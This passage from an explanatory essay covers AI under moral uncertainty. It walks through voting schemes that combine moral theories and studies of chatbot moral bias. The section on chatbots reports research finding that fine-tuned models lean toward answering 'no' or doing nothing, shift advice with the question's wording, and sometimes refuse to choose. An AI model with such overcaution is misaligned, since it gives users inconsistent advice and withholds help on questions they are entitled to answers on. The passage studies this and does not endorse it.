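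In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program gets the same number of votes, which it can cast for or against any action, and its votes count in proportion to the theory's credence. In a single decision, each program learns to cast all its votes for its favorite action. The theory with more credence then always wins, however many people are on the track, and the trolley never goes toward the two people. With two theories, this gives the same result as My Favorite Theory. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes followed the first, the programs learned to save votes for the more important decision, so the stakes began to affect the outcome.

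*Variance voting* eliminates tactical voting. It divides each theory's scores by a measure of how widely they spread, then adds them up, weighted by the credences. If we treat the example above as a one-off choice with equal credences, the compromise of diverting wins with 0.49, while doing nothing gets −0.21 and pushing gets −0.27.

The result depends heavily on how the spread is measured. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged it over many situations with different numbers of people on the track, so a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake. If they had measured it over only the options at hand, the theory with more credence would have determined any choice between two options. The $100 donor's money would then go to the human charity, as it does when she compares her views in Lockhart's way.

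Variance voting also has a flaw that resembles the decoy effect in people. In a one-off choice between diverting the trolley toward one person and letting it hit ten, the program diverts it if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding a button that sets off a disaster, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, raises that threshold to about 0.77, even though neither theory would ever favor pressing it. The −300 widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the gap between one victim and ten becomes small by comparison. Removing the button from the options solves the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to do the same in more complicated cases. Nash voting was unaffected by the button.

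These programs aren't trained on human choices, so they can't pick up people's excuses or sensitivity to wording. They come closest to correcting human bias, and the designer supplies the moral theories, the credence in each and the voting rule. Training produced the intended compromises, but only in tiny simulated worlds where someone had already written down each theory's verdict on every outcome.

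Later work dropped the assumption that the outcomes of a program's actions are known. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) sets out a method for planning a series of actions when both the outcomes and the right moral theory are uncertain. The people who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects, choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. A ranking is easier to agree on than exact credences, but it can't show how much more likely one theory is than another, so the method can't reproduce the $100 donor's switch at a credence of 0.25.

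### Theories learned from ordinary people

Few real situations come with scores for each moral theory. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three language models to produce these scores, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The system scores each possible action with all three models, divides the scores by their spread and adds them with equal weights. They justified the equal weights with a survey in which philosophers gave the three families of theory similar support (31 to 37 percent).

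Takeshita and colleagues aimed for something close to correcting human bias, since they wanted to avoid relying on commonsense morality where it might be wrong. But their training examples came from online workers without special training in ethics. For the utilitarian examples, the workers had rated how good a situation was for the person it described, not for everyone affected. Training on such ratings does little to make a "utilitarian" model count the hens that the donor is worried about. The system therefore still learns from ordinary people's judgments, with whatever biases they contain, even though the examples are labelled with the names of philosophical theories.

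Another problem is that the deontological model outputs the probability that an action is permissible, which measures the model's confidence, not how serious a wrong would be. Takeshita and colleagues recognize that a probability doesn't measure choiceworthiness, and they describe a way to convert such outputs into rankings. Rankings avoid this confusion, but they don't reflect how much is at stake under that theory.

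They report that the combined verdicts correlated somewhat with commonsense morality and were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods. Three doctoral students in philosophy judged a sample of 40 items. The system is supposed to improve on common sense, so the correlation is hard to interpret. It could mean that the theories support common sense or that the online workers did.

### How chatbots lean toward "no" and toward doing nothing

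Developers train chatbots on a vast amount of text and then adjust them to give answers people rate highly. They usually don't write down moral theories and assign each a probability of being right. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared chatbots' moral choices with people's own in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative American sample and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Newer models have since replaced all four. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, set moral rules against good consequences. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

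The models were more altruistic than people in the second kind of dilemma. In the first kind, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting. The second study, with 474 people, found this bias again, and most of the models also tended to answer "no". The third, with 491 people, found both tendencies in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

A preference for doing nothing, called omission bias, is easy to confuse with a preference for answering "no". Suppose you hate your job, but it helps a lot of people. If you ask a chatbot "Should I quit?", both biases favor "no". If you ask "Should I stay?", omission bias favors "yes", while the bias toward "no" still favors "no". Cheung and colleagues could tell the two apart because they asked each question both ways.

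404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In the Reddit dilemmas, changing which answer counted as "yes" shifted people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average. For the four models, the shift was between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

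Someone who thinks an action might be gravely wrong has a reason to hold back, as the Jansenists would have insisted, so doing nothing when in doubt can be a reasonable policy. But no rule for moral uncertainty supports advice that changes with the wording of the question. If the donor asked one of these models whether to move her $100 to the animal charity, and then whether to leave it with the human charity, the model might answer "no" both times.

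#### Where the tendencies come from

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only on text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to say "no". The chatbot training, which was meant to improve the model's behavior, therefore seems to have introduced both biases.

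This evidence bears on whether AI systems copy human biases as well as whether they correct them. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers are a poor guide to what they would choose themselves. A rater may find a cautious "no" acceptable each time she sees one without noticing that the same model also answers "no" to the opposite question. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in experiments, behaved more like people in these two respects. It might still have picked up other human biases, such as sensitivity to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. The comparison did not test for these, and it covered only one family of models.

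Developers could train these tendencies away, but they would have to decide which ones to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it performs in the world. That standard is workable for guessing the price of a house but harder to apply to moral choices, because people disagree about what counts as performing well.

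#### Other models and other wordings

The tendency to say "no" varies between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* gave two trolley dilemmas to GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. It asked each model each question 1,000 times.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
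| Pull a lever, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push a man, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push a man, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

o1-mini told people to pull the lever 99 percent of the time, which a model with a fixed preference for "no" or for inaction would not do. But trolley problems are so famous that a model may have learned a stock answer to them, so this is weak evidence about how o1-mini would handle a less familiar dilemma. GPT-4o sometimes answered the lever question with "yes", sometimes with "no", and sometimes with a discussion of how hard the question is. A chatbot user usually asks once, and so would see one of these answers without learning that the model gives all three.

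Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models also changed their moral judgments when the options had the labels "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral views don't hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the answers. If researchers ask each question in only one form, they can't separate a moral preference from a reaction to the format. Cheung and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reversing their questions.

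Researchers also sometimes make a model choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, they gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered. When a model replied that as an AI it had no moral preferences, they told it to pick one of the options. This makes the answers comparable with people's, but as with the kidney choices, it hides any reluctance to choose.

### What tests of language models measure

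*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters of them compared a model's answers with a reference answer, often one supplied by online workers or experts. This method rewards models for copying whoever supplied the reference, and it makes little sense for questions on which reasonable people disagree. Forty-one percent of the studies checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only 15 percent assessed whether its answer was reasonable.

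*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) puts five ethical questions to each model in 161 successive rounds and checks the answers for consistency using the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the same standard that people met in the war dilemma. This can be a demanding test, but a model can be perfectly consistent while ignoring stakes or giving no weight to views it treats as improbable.

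A researcher could test how a model handles moral doubt by giving it the donor's problem. Each prompt would state her credence of 0.3 in the animals-too view, and the researcher would vary how much the animal charity is worth on that view. As with the donor, the value at which the model switches to the animal charity, if it ever does, would help show which rule it follows. Replacing 0.3 with "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4" would test for ambiguity aversion.

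The researcher would need to ask about each charity in turn, so that "yes" doesn't always favor the same one, and to vary which charity already has the money. Otherwise, a model that tends to answer "no" could appear to follow My Favorite Theory. Even then, the test would show only how the model reasons about a credence that the researcher supplies. An assistant that works with real donors would first have to detect that it lacks the donor's credence. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, only three tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.
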